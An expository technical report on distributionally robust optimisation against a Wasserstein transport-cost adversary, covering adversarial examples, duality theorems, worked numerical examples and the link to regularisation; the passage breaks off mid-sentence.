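# Distributionally robust optimisation against an adversary who moves the data distribution at a transport cost

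## The learner, the adversary and the cost of moving data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimisation for making decisions when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of possible probability distributions and picks the decision whose worst average loss across the set is lowest. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places DRO between two older approaches. Stochastic programming assumes one distribution and minimises the average loss under it. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and guards against the single worst outcome, which can make its decisions overly cautious. DRO is usually credited to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

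In machine learning, the decision is which model to choose, and the uncertainty is about the data the model will be used on. One way to build the set of distributions is to start from the available data and imagine an adversary who shifts probability mass, with each move adding to a total transport cost. The set contains every distribution the adversary can produce while keeping that total within a fixed limit.

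### Loss, risk and ordinary training

A data point is a pair z = (x, y), where x is the input (say, the pixels of a photograph) and y is the correct label. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on z. For a classifier, the natural loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show how to improve the model. In practice, people instead minimise a smooth surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

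The risk of a model under a distribution P is its average loss, E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)], with Z drawn from P. The clean distribution P0 is the one the data come from before any attack. P0 is unknown, so a learner with n data points uses the empirical distribution in its place, which puts mass 1/n on each point. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which chooses θ to minimise the average loss over those n points.

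### A panda and a gibbon

Accurate classifiers trained by ERM can fail on images changed too slightly for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. They moved every pixel value in a picture of a panda up or down by 0.007, which on the network's number scale is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. A radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints the picture with the network's confidence, which was 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it.

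The altered picture is an adversarial example. Croce and Hein (2020) give the general definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Given an input that the classifier labels correctly, a distance d and a limit ε, an adversarial example is any valid input within distance ε of the original that the classifier labels differently. For images, d is usually the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm).

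Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a small change can have a large effect because it is spread over very many inputs. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If each input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the rise is 10.5, although no input has moved by more than 0.007. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, because about half of them lower the sum. The large effect depends on choosing the direction of each shift, which is why the theory uses an adversary rather than noise.

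### The adversary who attacks each point separately

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the learner's task against such an attacker as a single problem:

minimise over θ the average, over data points (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ].

The learner solves the outer minimisation, and the attacker solves the inner maximisation by adding to each input the most damaging change δ of size at most ε. This attacker is called the pointwise adversary because the limit ε applies to each data point separately, so changing one point does not affect how much the attacker can change another.

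For a neural network, the inner maximum has no formula and the loss has many separate peaks as a function of δ, so attacks approximate the maximum. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, replaces the loss with its linear approximation at x. A linear function over a box is highest at a corner, so the attack takes a single step to x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ), which requires one gradient computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images.

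Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient at each one and moving the point back into the allowed region if it has left. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but a point with higher loss could still exist.

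Training on adversarial examples reduces a network's error on them far more than training on random noise does. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into the training of their MNIST network, its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A control network trained on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

Robust accuracy is the lowest share of correct predictions that an adversary can force within its limits. Any one attack gives only an upper bound on it, because the attack may miss a damaging point. The standard test is AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's tuning-free ensemble of four attacks. They tried it on more than 50 classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two. *VanillaBench* (2026) and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still treat it as the accepted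 test.

### Moving probability mass

The adversary changes the data distribution by moving probability mass, and the ground cost c(z, z0) is the transport cost per unit of mass moved from z0 to z. It is never negative, and it is zero when z = z0. The ground cost is usually a power of a distance, d(z, z0)^p, but other choices are possible, and later work makes heavy use of this freedom. If the cost is infinite whenever the label changes, the adversary can change only the inputs.

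A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much mass goes from each clean location to each new one. For finitely many points it is a table with a row for each clean point and a column for each destination. Each row sums to the mass that the clean point started with, and each column sums to the mass that its destination receives. Kuhn and colleagues describe a plan as an instruction for reshaping one pile of sand into another. The mass at a single point can be split, so a plan may send half of a data point's mass elsewhere and leave the rest in place.

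Many plans turn the clean distribution into a given new one, and some are wasteful. The Wasserstein distance takes the cheapest:

W_p(P, P0) = ( lowest average of d(z, z0)^p over all transport plans )^(1/p).

For p = 1 this is the average distance the mass travels. A larger p gives more weight to long journeys. At p = ∞ the distance is the smallest possible length of the longest journey and, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, no longer depends on how much mass makes that journey.

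For two sets of points on a line, the transport cost is easy to calculate by sorting both sets, pairing their points in order from lowest to highest, and averaging the p-th powers of the gaps. *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* (2017) gives the formula. By a standard result, the same pairing is optimal for every convex cost, and Peyré (2025) gives the matching algorithm in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*.

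Take clean points at 0, 2 and 6, each with mass 1/3, and suppose the new points are 1, 2 and 8. In sorted order the gaps are 1, 0 and 2. So W_1 = (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1, W_2 = √((1 + 0 + 4)/3) ≈ 1.29 and W_∞ = 2. A plan that crosses over, sending 0 to 2 and 2 to 1, reaches the same new distribution but has gaps of 2, 1 and 2, for an average of 5/3. The definition discards it. Here is the same clean set with three different destinations:

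| New points | Gaps | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 8 | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 1.29 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 9 | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The three attacks are equally large under W_1, but under W_∞ the last is three times as large as the first. W_p never decreases as p increases, so for a fixed radius, a larger p permits a smaller set of distributions.

### The main problem

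The transport ball of radius ε is the set of all distributions P with W_p(P, P0) ≤ ε. The learner's problem is then

minimise over θ the maximum, over all P with W_p(P, P0) ≤ ε, of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)].

The inner maximum is the worst-case risk, and the attacker who achieves it is the distributional adversary. The limit now applies to the data as a whole, so an adversary who leaves most points alone can move the rest further.

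Suppose a model gives the right answer everywhere below 9 and the wrong one from 9 upwards, so its error rate on the three points 0, 2 and 6 is zero. A pointwise adversary with ε = 1 can move the point at 6 only as far as 7, which leaves the error rate at zero. A distributional adversary with p = 1 and the same radius can leave 0 and 2 in place and move the third point from 6 to 9. This moves 1/3 of the mass a distance of 3, so the transport cost is 1/3 × 3 = 1, exactly the allowance, and the error rate rises to 1/3.

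With p = 2, moving mass the same distance has a transport cost of 3² = 9 per unit, so the adversary can move only 1/9, a third of the mass at that point, and the error rate is 1/9. With p = ∞, no mass may move further than 1, and the error rate returns to zero, as it was for the pointwise adversary, who is a special case of the distributional one.

Three symbols describe how strongly the adversary is held back. The radius ε limits the Wasserstein distance. The average budget ρ = ε^p limits the average cost before the p-th root, so that with p = 2 a radius of 0.5 and a budget of 0.25 are the same restriction. The price γ replaces the limit with a charge: the adversary may go anywhere but pays γ per unit of transport cost, and so maximises

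E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γ × (cost of moving P0 to P).

A larger γ makes the adversary weaker. In the example with p = 1, moving a unit of mass from 6 to 9 adds 1 to the loss and costs 3γ, so the adversary does it whenever γ is below 1/3. With p = 2, the same move costs 9γ and the threshold falls to 1/9.

The letters ρ and γ follow *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017). That paper defines the Wasserstein distance without the root, so its limit is a budget rather than a radius. In Kuhn and colleagues' survey, γ is instead a transport plan, and r stands for both the radius and the budget. Mądry and colleagues write ρ(θ) for the learner's loss under attack.

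### Why move mass instead of reweighting it

An older approach in DRO measures how close two distributions are with a divergence instead of a transport cost. A divergence compares the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same points. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution with weights p_i on points where the clean weights are q_i, it is the sum of p_i·log(p_i/q_i), and it is infinite if the new distribution puts any mass where the clean one has none.

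A KL ball of any finite radius around an empirical distribution cannot model adversarial examples that move data points to new values, because distributions in the ball can change only the weights of the original points. Moving the point at 6 to 6.001 makes the KL divergence from the clean data infinite, while W_1 is about 0.0003. By contrast, raising the weight on 6 from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowering the other two weights to 1/4 gives a KL divergence of about 0.06.

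In the example, reweighting does no harm because the model is right at 0, 2 and 6 and its errors begin at 9, where there are no data. More generally, reweighting can never raise the risk above the largest loss at any data point. The altered panda image that was classified as a gibbon was not in the data, so an adversary who can only reweight the data could not have produced it. A transport ball, by construction, includes distributions that put mass on such unseen points. Sinha and colleagues describe this as robustness, "in a sense", to unseen data.

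Kuhn and colleagues show that divergence balls contain only distributions on the same points as the data when the divergence is KL or Pearson's χ², which averages squared relative changes in weight. Balls based on the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, or on total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, can also include distributions that put weight on other points. Researchers who use those two often add the restriction to the data points as a separate constraint. *What is WDRO?*, a page in the documentation of the transport-based DRO software library skwdro, is therefore a little too broad in stating that the restriction holds for divergence balls in general.

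Without it, total variation does let the adversary reach new points, but it isn't useful here because it ignores how far the data move. Kuhn and colleagues show that it is itself a transport cost under which every move costs 1, whatever the distance. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the adversary may replace a tenth of the photographs with any images, and a faint change to a picture of a panda costs as much as swapping it for a picture of a fire engine. A cost that grows with distance captures the idea of a small perturbation.

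Reweighting suits cases where the data points are right but their proportions are wrong. For example, a hospital's future patients may be older than its past ones, even though its records already include every kind of patient. A transport ball can express this change too, but doing so uses much of the budget because mass has to travel the whole way from one data point to another. The reweighting with a KL divergence of 0.06 has a W_1 distance of 0.83, most of a budget of 1. From 2023 onwards, several authors let the adversary both move and reweight the data, with a separate penalty for each.

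## Up to 2019: how the worst case over a transport ball became computable

In 1958, Scarf solved the newsvendor problem in two steps. According to *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024), he first used duality to find the demand distribution with the highest total cost, then chose the order quantity that minimises this worst-case cost. Duality replaces a maximisation with a minimisation over different variables that has the same optimal value. More than fifty years later, the same two steps, again using duality, worked for transport balls.

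Early work on DRO mostly kept Scarf's kind of set, which contains every distribution with certain means, variances or other moments. Such a set is hard to narrow down, because very different distributions can share the same moments. Equal masses at 2 and 4 have mean 3 and variance 1, and so does a distribution with 3/4 of its mass at 3 and 1/8 at each of 1 and 5. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) object that the approach rests on the "curious assumption" that someone knows the moments exactly and nothing else about the distribution. They cite an earlier finding that Scarf's worst case puts all the probability on two demand values, and that the order quantity chosen to guard against it does badly under more likely patterns of demand.

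From about 2013, researchers turned to balls around the observed data, whose radius they could shrink as more data came in. The first popular choice was the divergence ball, which ignores how far apart two values are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with three versions of a photograph, each summarised by how many pixels it has at each of 256 grey levels. The decision-maker holds a copy that has lost some contrast. The KL divergence between the true image and this copy is 5.05, but the divergence between a version too dark to show much detail and the copy is 2.33. Any KL ball around the copy large enough to include the true image therefore includes the dark one too. In W_1 distance, the true image is closer to the copy than the dark one is, at 30.7 compared with 84.0.

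Pflug and Wozabal used a transport ball in 2007 to choose investment portfolios. With Pichler, they showed in 2012 that as the radius of the ball grows, the portfolio that does best in the worst case approaches an equal split across all the assets. Results like this relied on a loss that is linear in the uncertain returns, which gives the worst case a simple formula. For most other losses, there was no efficient way to compute the worst case.

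### Why the search looked hopeless

If data points could take only a few possible values, the worst case would be easy to find. The transport plan would be a finite table, and the risk and transport cost would both be weighted sums of its entries. The problem would then be a linear programme, which standard software can solve at large sizes. But an MNIST digit has 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each, so there are about 10^1888 possible images, and the table would need a column for each. If pixel values can vary continuously, the number of columns is infinite.

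Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, describe the best earlier method. Wozabal had shown that the corners of a transport ball, meaning the distributions that are not mixtures of others in the ball, put their mass on a fixed number of points. The method therefore searched over the positions and masses of those points. This problem is finite but not convex, so the search could stop at a local peak and was not guaranteed to find the true worst case. It also took a great deal of computation. Researchers believed that transport balls made a problem harder than it would be with a known distribution, whereas moment sets often made it easier.

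### The duality theorem

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn removed the difficulty for a large class of losses. In April 2016, two groups independently posted much more general versions within days of each other: Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, and Gao and Kleywegt. The three papers appeared in journals in 2018, 2019 and 2023. All three use λ where this report uses γ.

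For a fixed model with loss ℓ(z) and a budget ρ > 0, the theorem is

max over P with transport cost at most ρ of E_P[ℓ(Z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P0[φ_γ(Z0)] },

where φ_γ is the penalised loss,

φ_γ(z0) = max over z of { ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z0) }.

(If no distribution or point reaches the maximum, "max" means the least upper bound.)

The left side is a search over infinitely many distributions, while the right side is a search over a single number, the multiplier γ, with a separate search at each data point for the best place to send it. The penalised loss is the largest loss the adversary can achieve by moving z0, after subtracting γ times the transport cost. It is never below ℓ(z0) because leaving the point in place has zero transport cost. Blanchet and Murthy stress that the right side involves only the clean distribution, which is usually easy to average over or sample from.

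### Every price gives an upper bound

Half of the theorem takes four lines. Choose any distribution P within the budget and any price γ ≥ 0, and let π be a transport plan from P0 to P whose average cost is at most ρ. Then

1. E_P[ℓ(Z)] = E_π[ℓ(Z)], because the plan delivers its mass according to P.
2. This equals E_π[ℓ(Z) − γ·c(Z, Z0)] + γ·E_π[c(Z, Z0)], by subtracting the charge and adding it back.
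3. This is at most E_π[ℓ(Z) − γ·c(Z, Z0)] + γρ, because the plan costs no more than ρ.
4. This is at most E_P0[φ_γ(Z0)] + γρ, because φ_γ(z0) is the largest value that the bracket can take for mass starting at z0.

The first expression doesn't depend on γ and the last doesn't depend on P. So the risk of every permitted attack is at most the bound for every γ ≥ 0, and the worst-case risk is at most the lowest of these bounds. This inequality, called weak duality, needs almost no conditions. Even a badly chosen γ gives a valid but loose guarantee.

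### Two data points and a squared loss

Take two data points, 1 and 3, each with mass 1/2. Let the loss be ℓ(z) = z²/2 and the cost (z − z0)², so p = 2, and set the budget at ρ = 0.05. The clean risk is (0.5 + 4.5)/2 = 2.5.

To find the penalised loss, maximise z²/2 − γ(z − z0)² over z. Setting the derivative z − 2γ(z − z0) to zero gives z = 2γz0/(2γ − 1), and substituting this back gives

φ_γ(z0) = γz0²/(2γ − 1).

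This holds for γ > 1/2. For smaller γ, the loss grows at least as fast as γ times the transport cost, and the adversary can gain without limit by moving the data further away.

The average of z0² over the two points is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the right side of the theorem is the minimum over γ of

0.05γ + 5γ/(2γ − 1).

The derivative is 0.05 − 5/(2γ − 1)², which is zero when 2γ − 1 = 10. The bound is therefore smallest at γ = 5.5, where it equals 0.275 + 2.75 = 3.025.

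At this price each point moves to 11/10 of its old value, which sends 1 to 1.1 and 3 to 3.3. The average cost is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, exactly the budget, and the risk at the new points is (1.21 + 10.89)/4 = 3.025. A permitted attack reaches the upper bound, so both are optimal. The same calculation at two other prices shows what goes wrong away from the best one:

| Price γ | Points move to | Average cost | Risk after the move | Upper bound |
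|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 and 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.15 |
| 5.5 | 1.1 and 3.3 | 0.05 | 3.025 | 3.025 |
| 10.5 | 1.05 and 3.15 | 0.0125 | 2.756 | 3.15 |

With a transport penalty of 3, the adversary's attack uses four times the budget, so it isn't permitted. With a penalty of 10.5, the attack is permitted but uses only a quarter of the budget.

The point at 3 moves three times as far as the point at 1 because the loss is three times as steep at 3. If both points moved the same distance, √0.05 ≈ 0.224, the transport cost would be the same but the risk would rise only to about 2.972.

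### Why the gap closes

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) later gave the shortest proof that the two sides are always equal. It treats the worst-case risk as a function R(ρ) of the budget ρ. This function never falls as ρ grows, and it is concave, meaning that each extra unit of budget adds no more risk than the one before. Suppose an attack with budget ρ1 is applied to half of the mass at every data point, and an attack with budget ρ2 to the other half. The mixture has a transport cost of at most (ρ1 + ρ2)/2, and its risk is the average of the two attacks' risks, so the worst-case risk at budget (ρ1 + ρ2)/2 is at least that average.

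Now draw straight lines that lie on or above the graph of R. For a given slope γ, the lowest such line crosses the vertical axis at the maximum over ρ of R(ρ) − γρ. For every positive budget, a concave curve coincides with the lowest of its covering lines, so

R(ρ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (the height at which the line of slope γ crosses the axis) }.

That height is the largest value of risk minus γ times transport cost that an adversary can reach when the total cost is unlimited. Moving one data point then doesn't restrict how the others can move, so the adversary can choose the best destination for each separately. The maximum is therefore the average penalised loss, E_P0[φ_γ(Z0)], and substituting it into the formula gives the theorem. Going from the curve to its lines and back takes a pair of Legendre transforms, a standard operation on functions of one variable.

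In the example, R(ρ) = (√5 + √ρ)²/2 is concave, and its slope at ρ = 0.05 is 5.5. This slope is the optimal dual multiplier, the rate at which extra budget raises the worst-case risk. Increasing ρ from 0.05 to 0.051 therefore raises the risk by about 0.0055.

Gao and Kleywegt's proof has the advantage of constructing an attack. If the penalty γ rises slightly, the penalised loss at z0 falls at a rate equal to the transport cost of the best move from z0. The slope of the upper bound in γ is therefore ρ minus the average transport cost of the best moves. This slope is zero where the bound is lowest, so an adversary who makes the best move from each point at that γ uses exactly the budget ρ and reaches the bound.

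Sometimes a near and a far destination tie for best at the same multiplier, and the slope jumps from negative to positive without passing through zero. Moving all the mass to the near destination then leaves some of the budget unused, while moving it all to the far one exceeds the budget. The adversary can still use exactly ρ by sending part of the mass to each, which is why a transport plan has to be able to split the mass at a point.

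The slope also gives a practical way to find the best γ. The upper bound is convex in γ, so every local minimum is global. One can try a value of γ, compute the adversary's best moves, and then raise γ if their transport cost is more than ρ or lower it if the cost is less.

### The conditions

The four papers prove the theorem under different assumptions, and those of Zhang and colleagues are the weakest.

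| Paper | Ground cost | Loss | Clean distribution | How the proof works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | a norm, with p = 1 | maximum of finitely many concave functions | empirical | duality for moment problems |
| Blanchet and Murthy | lower semicontinuous | upper semicontinuous | any | approximation by compact sets |
| Gao and Kleywegt | power of a distance | upper semicontinuous, later any | any | construction of a near-worst attack |
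| Zhang and colleagues | any, if staying put is free | any measurable function | any for which the swap below is valid | concavity in the budget |

An upper semicontinuous loss may jump, but it must take the higher value at the jump. The classification error is upper semicontinuous if inputs on the boundary between two answers count as mistakes. A lower semicontinuous cost may also jump, but it must take the lower value there. Zhang and colleagues also allow infinite costs, which covers the common case where the adversary cannot change labels.

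Their one substantial requirement is that when the adversary chooses the best destination for each point separately, the average of the individual maxima equals the maximum average over all transport plans. This always holds for a finite data set, because there are only finitely many choices to combine. For a continuous distribution, the best destinations might vary so irregularly from point to point that no transport plan can follow them, even approximately. Zhang and colleagues prove that the theorem holds for every positive budget exactly when this equality holds for every positive penalty per unit of transport cost, so no weaker condition would suffice.

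The theorem requires a positive budget ρ. Suppose all the data sit at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. With no budget the risk is 0, but any positive budget lets the adversary move all the data slightly and raise the risk to 1. The right side of the theorem is continuous in ρ, so it equals 1 even at ρ = 0.

The theorem can also hold with both sides infinite, which makes it useless. This happens when the loss grows faster than the transport cost. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which the data are at 0, the loss is z², and the cost of moving a unit of mass from z0 to z is |z − z0|. The adversary moves a fraction ε/r of the mass to a distant point r. The transport cost is ε whatever r is, but the risk is (ε/r)·r² = εr, which grows without bound as r increases. Gao and Kleywegt conclude that the order p should be at least as large as the growth rate of the loss,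 so a squared loss on unbounded data needs p = 2 or more.

### What the worst case looks like

Blanchet and Murthy give two conditions that together identify a worst-case plan and an optimal multiplier γ. The plan must move the mass from each z0 only to points z that maximise ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z0), and γ times the unused budget must be zero. So if γ is positive, the adversary uses the whole budget. If γ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest.

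Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists for N data points, there is one with at most N + 1 locations. At least N − 1 of the points move as a whole (or stay where they are), and at most one splits in two. They start from a worst case in which every data point may divide its mass between two best destinations. With those destinations fixed, let p_i be the fraction of point i that goes to the first. The risk and the cost are both linear in these fractions, so choosing them is a linear programme with N variables between 0 and 1 and one other constraint, the budget. Such a programme has an optimal solution at a corner, where at most one variable lies strictly between 0 and 1.

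The split occurs with the earlier classifier, which is right below 9 and wrong from 9 upwards. The data are 0, 2 and 6, the cost is the distance moved, and the budget is now 2. Moving the whole point at 6 to 9 costs 1, as before. Moving the whole point at 2 to 9 would cost 7/3, but only 1 of the budget is left, so the adversary moves 3/7 of it. The error rate becomes 1/3 + 1/7 = 10/21, or about 48%. The mass is now in N + 1 = 4 pieces, two of which are at 9.

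The theorem gives the same answer. For this loss, φ_γ is 1 − γ × (distance to the error region), or zero if that is negative. The bound is smallest at γ = 1/7, where the loss gained by moving the point at 2 into the error region equals γ times the distance moved. Its value there is 2/7 + (1/3)(1 − 3/7) = 10/21.

Gao and Kleywegt point out that this attack is greedy, since it moves the correctly classified points nearest the error region first and continues until the budget runs out. Blanchet and Murthy derive the equivalent for a continuous clean distribution. The worst-case probability of an event equals the clean probability of a larger event, which also includes every point that can be moved into the original event at a cost of at most 1/γ. They use this to bound the chance that an insurer's reserves run out when the model of those reserves is only approximately right.

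The adversary does not need to split the mass at a point if the loss is concave, the data space is convex and the cost is a convex function of the destination. Instead of sending half the mass to each of two places, the adversary could send all of it to their midpoint, at no greater cost and with at least as high a loss.

For other losses, one can imitate splitting by replacing each of the N data points with K copies of mass 1/(NK) and moving each copy as a whole. This turns the search over distributions into a search over the positions of NK points that share one transport budget. Gao and Kleywegt prove that, under a limit on how fast the loss can grow, the result approaches the true worst case as K increases. If the optimal multiplier on the transport budget is also strictly above the growth rate of the loss relative to the transport cost, the result falls short of the true worst case by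 at most a constant divided by NK.

A worst-case distribution need not exist. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the data sit at 0, the loss is the larger of 0 and z − 1, and the cost is |z − z0|. An adversary with budget ε can move 1/k of the mass to the point εk, for a risk of ε − 1/k once k is large enough. As k grows, the adversary moves less mass further and the risk approaches ε, but no attack reaches ε because the loss is always less than the distance travelled. For the losses they study, a worst-case distribution does exist if the set of possible data is closed and bounded, as it is for images with a fixed range of pixel values.

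### Losses that give a finite convex programme

The theorem replaces one impossible search with N smaller ones, but each can still be hard. Computing φ_γ(z0) means maximising ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z0) over all z, and if ℓ has many peaks there may be no reliable way to do it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn identified a broad class of losses for which the whole calculation becomes a finite convex programme, which means minimising a convex function of finitely many variables over a convex set. Any local minimum of such a problem is also global, and standard software can solve it to high precision.

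In this class, the loss is the largest of K concave functions ℓ_1, …, ℓ_K, the possible data form a closed convex set, and p = 1. The right side of the theorem is then

minimise γε + (s_1 + … + s_N)/N,

subject to s_i ≥ max over z of { ℓ_k(z) − γ‖z − z_i‖ } for every data point i and every piece k.

The variable s_i stands for the penalised loss at z_i. Taking the pieces one at a time makes each function being maximised concave, so any local maximum is also the global one. To remove the maximum over z, the proof uses the fact that −γ‖z − z_i‖ equals the minimum of v·(z − z_i) over all vectors v whose dual norm is at most γ. A minimax theorem then allows the minimum over v and the maximum over z to be swapped. For many common losses, the maximum over z now has a formula, and v becomes another variable for the software to choose. There are N × K such vectors, one for each data point and piece,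 so the size of the problem depends on the amount of data and the number of pieces but not on the radius of the ball.

The problem is a linear programme if every piece is a linear function plus a constant, the set of possible data points has flat faces, and distance is the sum or the maximum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. One example uses the hinge loss of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. This loss is the larger of 0 and 1 − y(w·x), where x is the input, y is its label and w is the vector of weights, so it has two such pieces when the labels are fixed. Another example is the probability that an engineering system leaves a safe region with flat sides.

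These results compute the worst case for a fixed decision, but the learner also has to choose the decision. When the loss is a maximum of linear pieces whose coefficients depend linearly on the decision, as they do for the hinge loss, the two steps combine into one convex programme. When the objective is instead the probability of leaving a safe region that depends on the decision, the combined problem is not convex. One can still check a given decision efficiently, but finding the best one remains hard.

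Smooth convex losses generally fall outside the class because they are not the maximum of finitely many concave pieces. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if p = 1 and the data can take any value in the whole space, the worst case for a convex loss is its ordinary average plus ε times its steepest slope, which links transport balls to regularisation. The squared loss in the worked example has unbounded slope, so its worst case with p = 1 is infinite. With a squared cost the problem is easy again because, for γ > 1/2, the charge curves more sharply than the loss, so the loss minus the charge has a single peak.

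The loss of a neural network, as a function of its input, has no such convenient shape. The theorem still holds, but the maximisation at each data point has many peaks. To address this, Sinha and colleagues in 2017 fixed the transport penalty at a level high enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss, as it does in the two-point example.

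## From 2015: how large the ball should be and what it guarantees on unseen data

Guarding against the adversary helps even a learner who expects no attack. The N data points are a random sample, so the empirical distribution P_N differs from the clean distribution P0 that produced them. ERM picks the model with the lowest average loss on the sample, and that loss usually understates the model's risk on new data. In the statistical reading of the transport ball, the adversary represents sampling error, so the learner centres the ball on P_N and makes it large enough to contain P0.

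If the ball contains P0, the adversary can choose P0, so the true risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk. This holds for every model at once, including the one the learner picks after seeing the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn based their 2015 guarantee on this argument. If the ball contains P0 for 95% of samples, the worst-case risk of the chosen model is a 95% upper confidence bound on its risk on new data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani point out in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2019) that such a bound needs no limit on how complex the models are.

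### Why the ball has to be so large

This generality requires a large radius. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) shows that the distance W_p(P_N, P0) shrinks at a rate of N^(−1/d) when the dimension d is more than 2p and the data have light enough tails.

For data spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, no better rate is possible. The cube can be cut into about N smaller ones, each with a side proportional to N^(−1/d). However large N is, there is at least a fixed positive probability that half of the small cubes contain no data point. A fixed share of the mass P0 puts in an empty cube is then at least half a side from any data point and has to travel that far. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, also give N^(−1/d) as the exact rate for W_1.

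At the rate N^(−1/d), halving the distance takes 2^d times as much data. A 32 × 32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, so for such images that is about 10^925 times as much. With 50,000 images, N^(−1/d) is 0.9965, so at this rate the distance is only about 0.35% smaller than with a single image.

These figures leave out the constant in front of the rate, but for pure noise one can estimate the distance itself. Suppose each of an image's 3072 pixel values is uniformly random between 0 and 1, and measure distance by the largest change to any value. A new image lies within 1 − s of a given data point with probability about exp(−3072·s²). The nearest of 50,000 data points is therefore at s ≈ √(ln 50,000 / 3072) ≈ 0.06, or a distance of about 0.94. Nearly all the mass has to travel about that far, so the ball needs a radius of at least roughly 0.94 to contain the true distribution. Even a radius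 of 0.5 lets the adversary turn every image into the same flat grey.

Photographs occupy fewer dimensions than random noise, and data that occupy fewer dimensions converge faster. In Fournier and Guillin's extreme case, where all the mass is at two points, W_1 shrinks as 1/√N. But even if photographs had only 30 effective dimensions, halving W_1 would take about a billion times as much data.

### For a linear model, the adversary is a penalty

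Containing P0 protects against every conceivable loss function, which is far more than a learner with a particular kind of model needs. Linear classifiers show this most clearly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the loss be the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))), which is cross-entropy for a linear model with weights w. The adversary cannot change labels and pays ‖x − x0‖ per unit of mass to move an input from x0 to x. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that for p = 1

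worst-case risk = average loss on the data + ε‖w‖_*,

where the dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

One half of the proof shows that the adversary cannot raise the average loss by more than ε‖w‖_*. The logistic loss, as a function of y(w·x), has a slope between −1 and 0, so it never rises by more than y(w·x) falls. Moving an input by a distance r changes w·x by at most r‖w‖_*, so it raises the loss by at most that amount. The transport plan moves inputs by at most ε on average, which gives the bound.

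The other half is an attack that comes as close to this limit as one likes. Take a small fraction q of the mass at every data point and move it a distance ε/q in the direction that lowers y(w·x) fastest. The average distance is q × ε/q = ε, as the budget allows. For the moved mass, y(w·x) has fallen by ‖w‖_*ε/q, and the logistic loss is always at least −y(w·x). So the risk after the attack is at least

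(1 − q) × (average loss) + ε‖w‖_* − q × (average of y(w·x) before the attack).

As q shrinks to zero, this approaches the formula.

The penalty depends on how the adversary's distance is measured. If w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the Euclidean distance is its own dual and gives a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If distance is instead the largest change to any input, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Statisticians had long added penalties like these to the training loss to prevent overfitting, and penalising the sum of the absolute weights is popular because it sets many weights to exactly zero. In the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues, the rise of 10.5 was also ε times this sum.

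The hinge loss of a support vector machine gives the same formula. For linear regression with squared loss and p = 2, Blanchet and colleagues obtained

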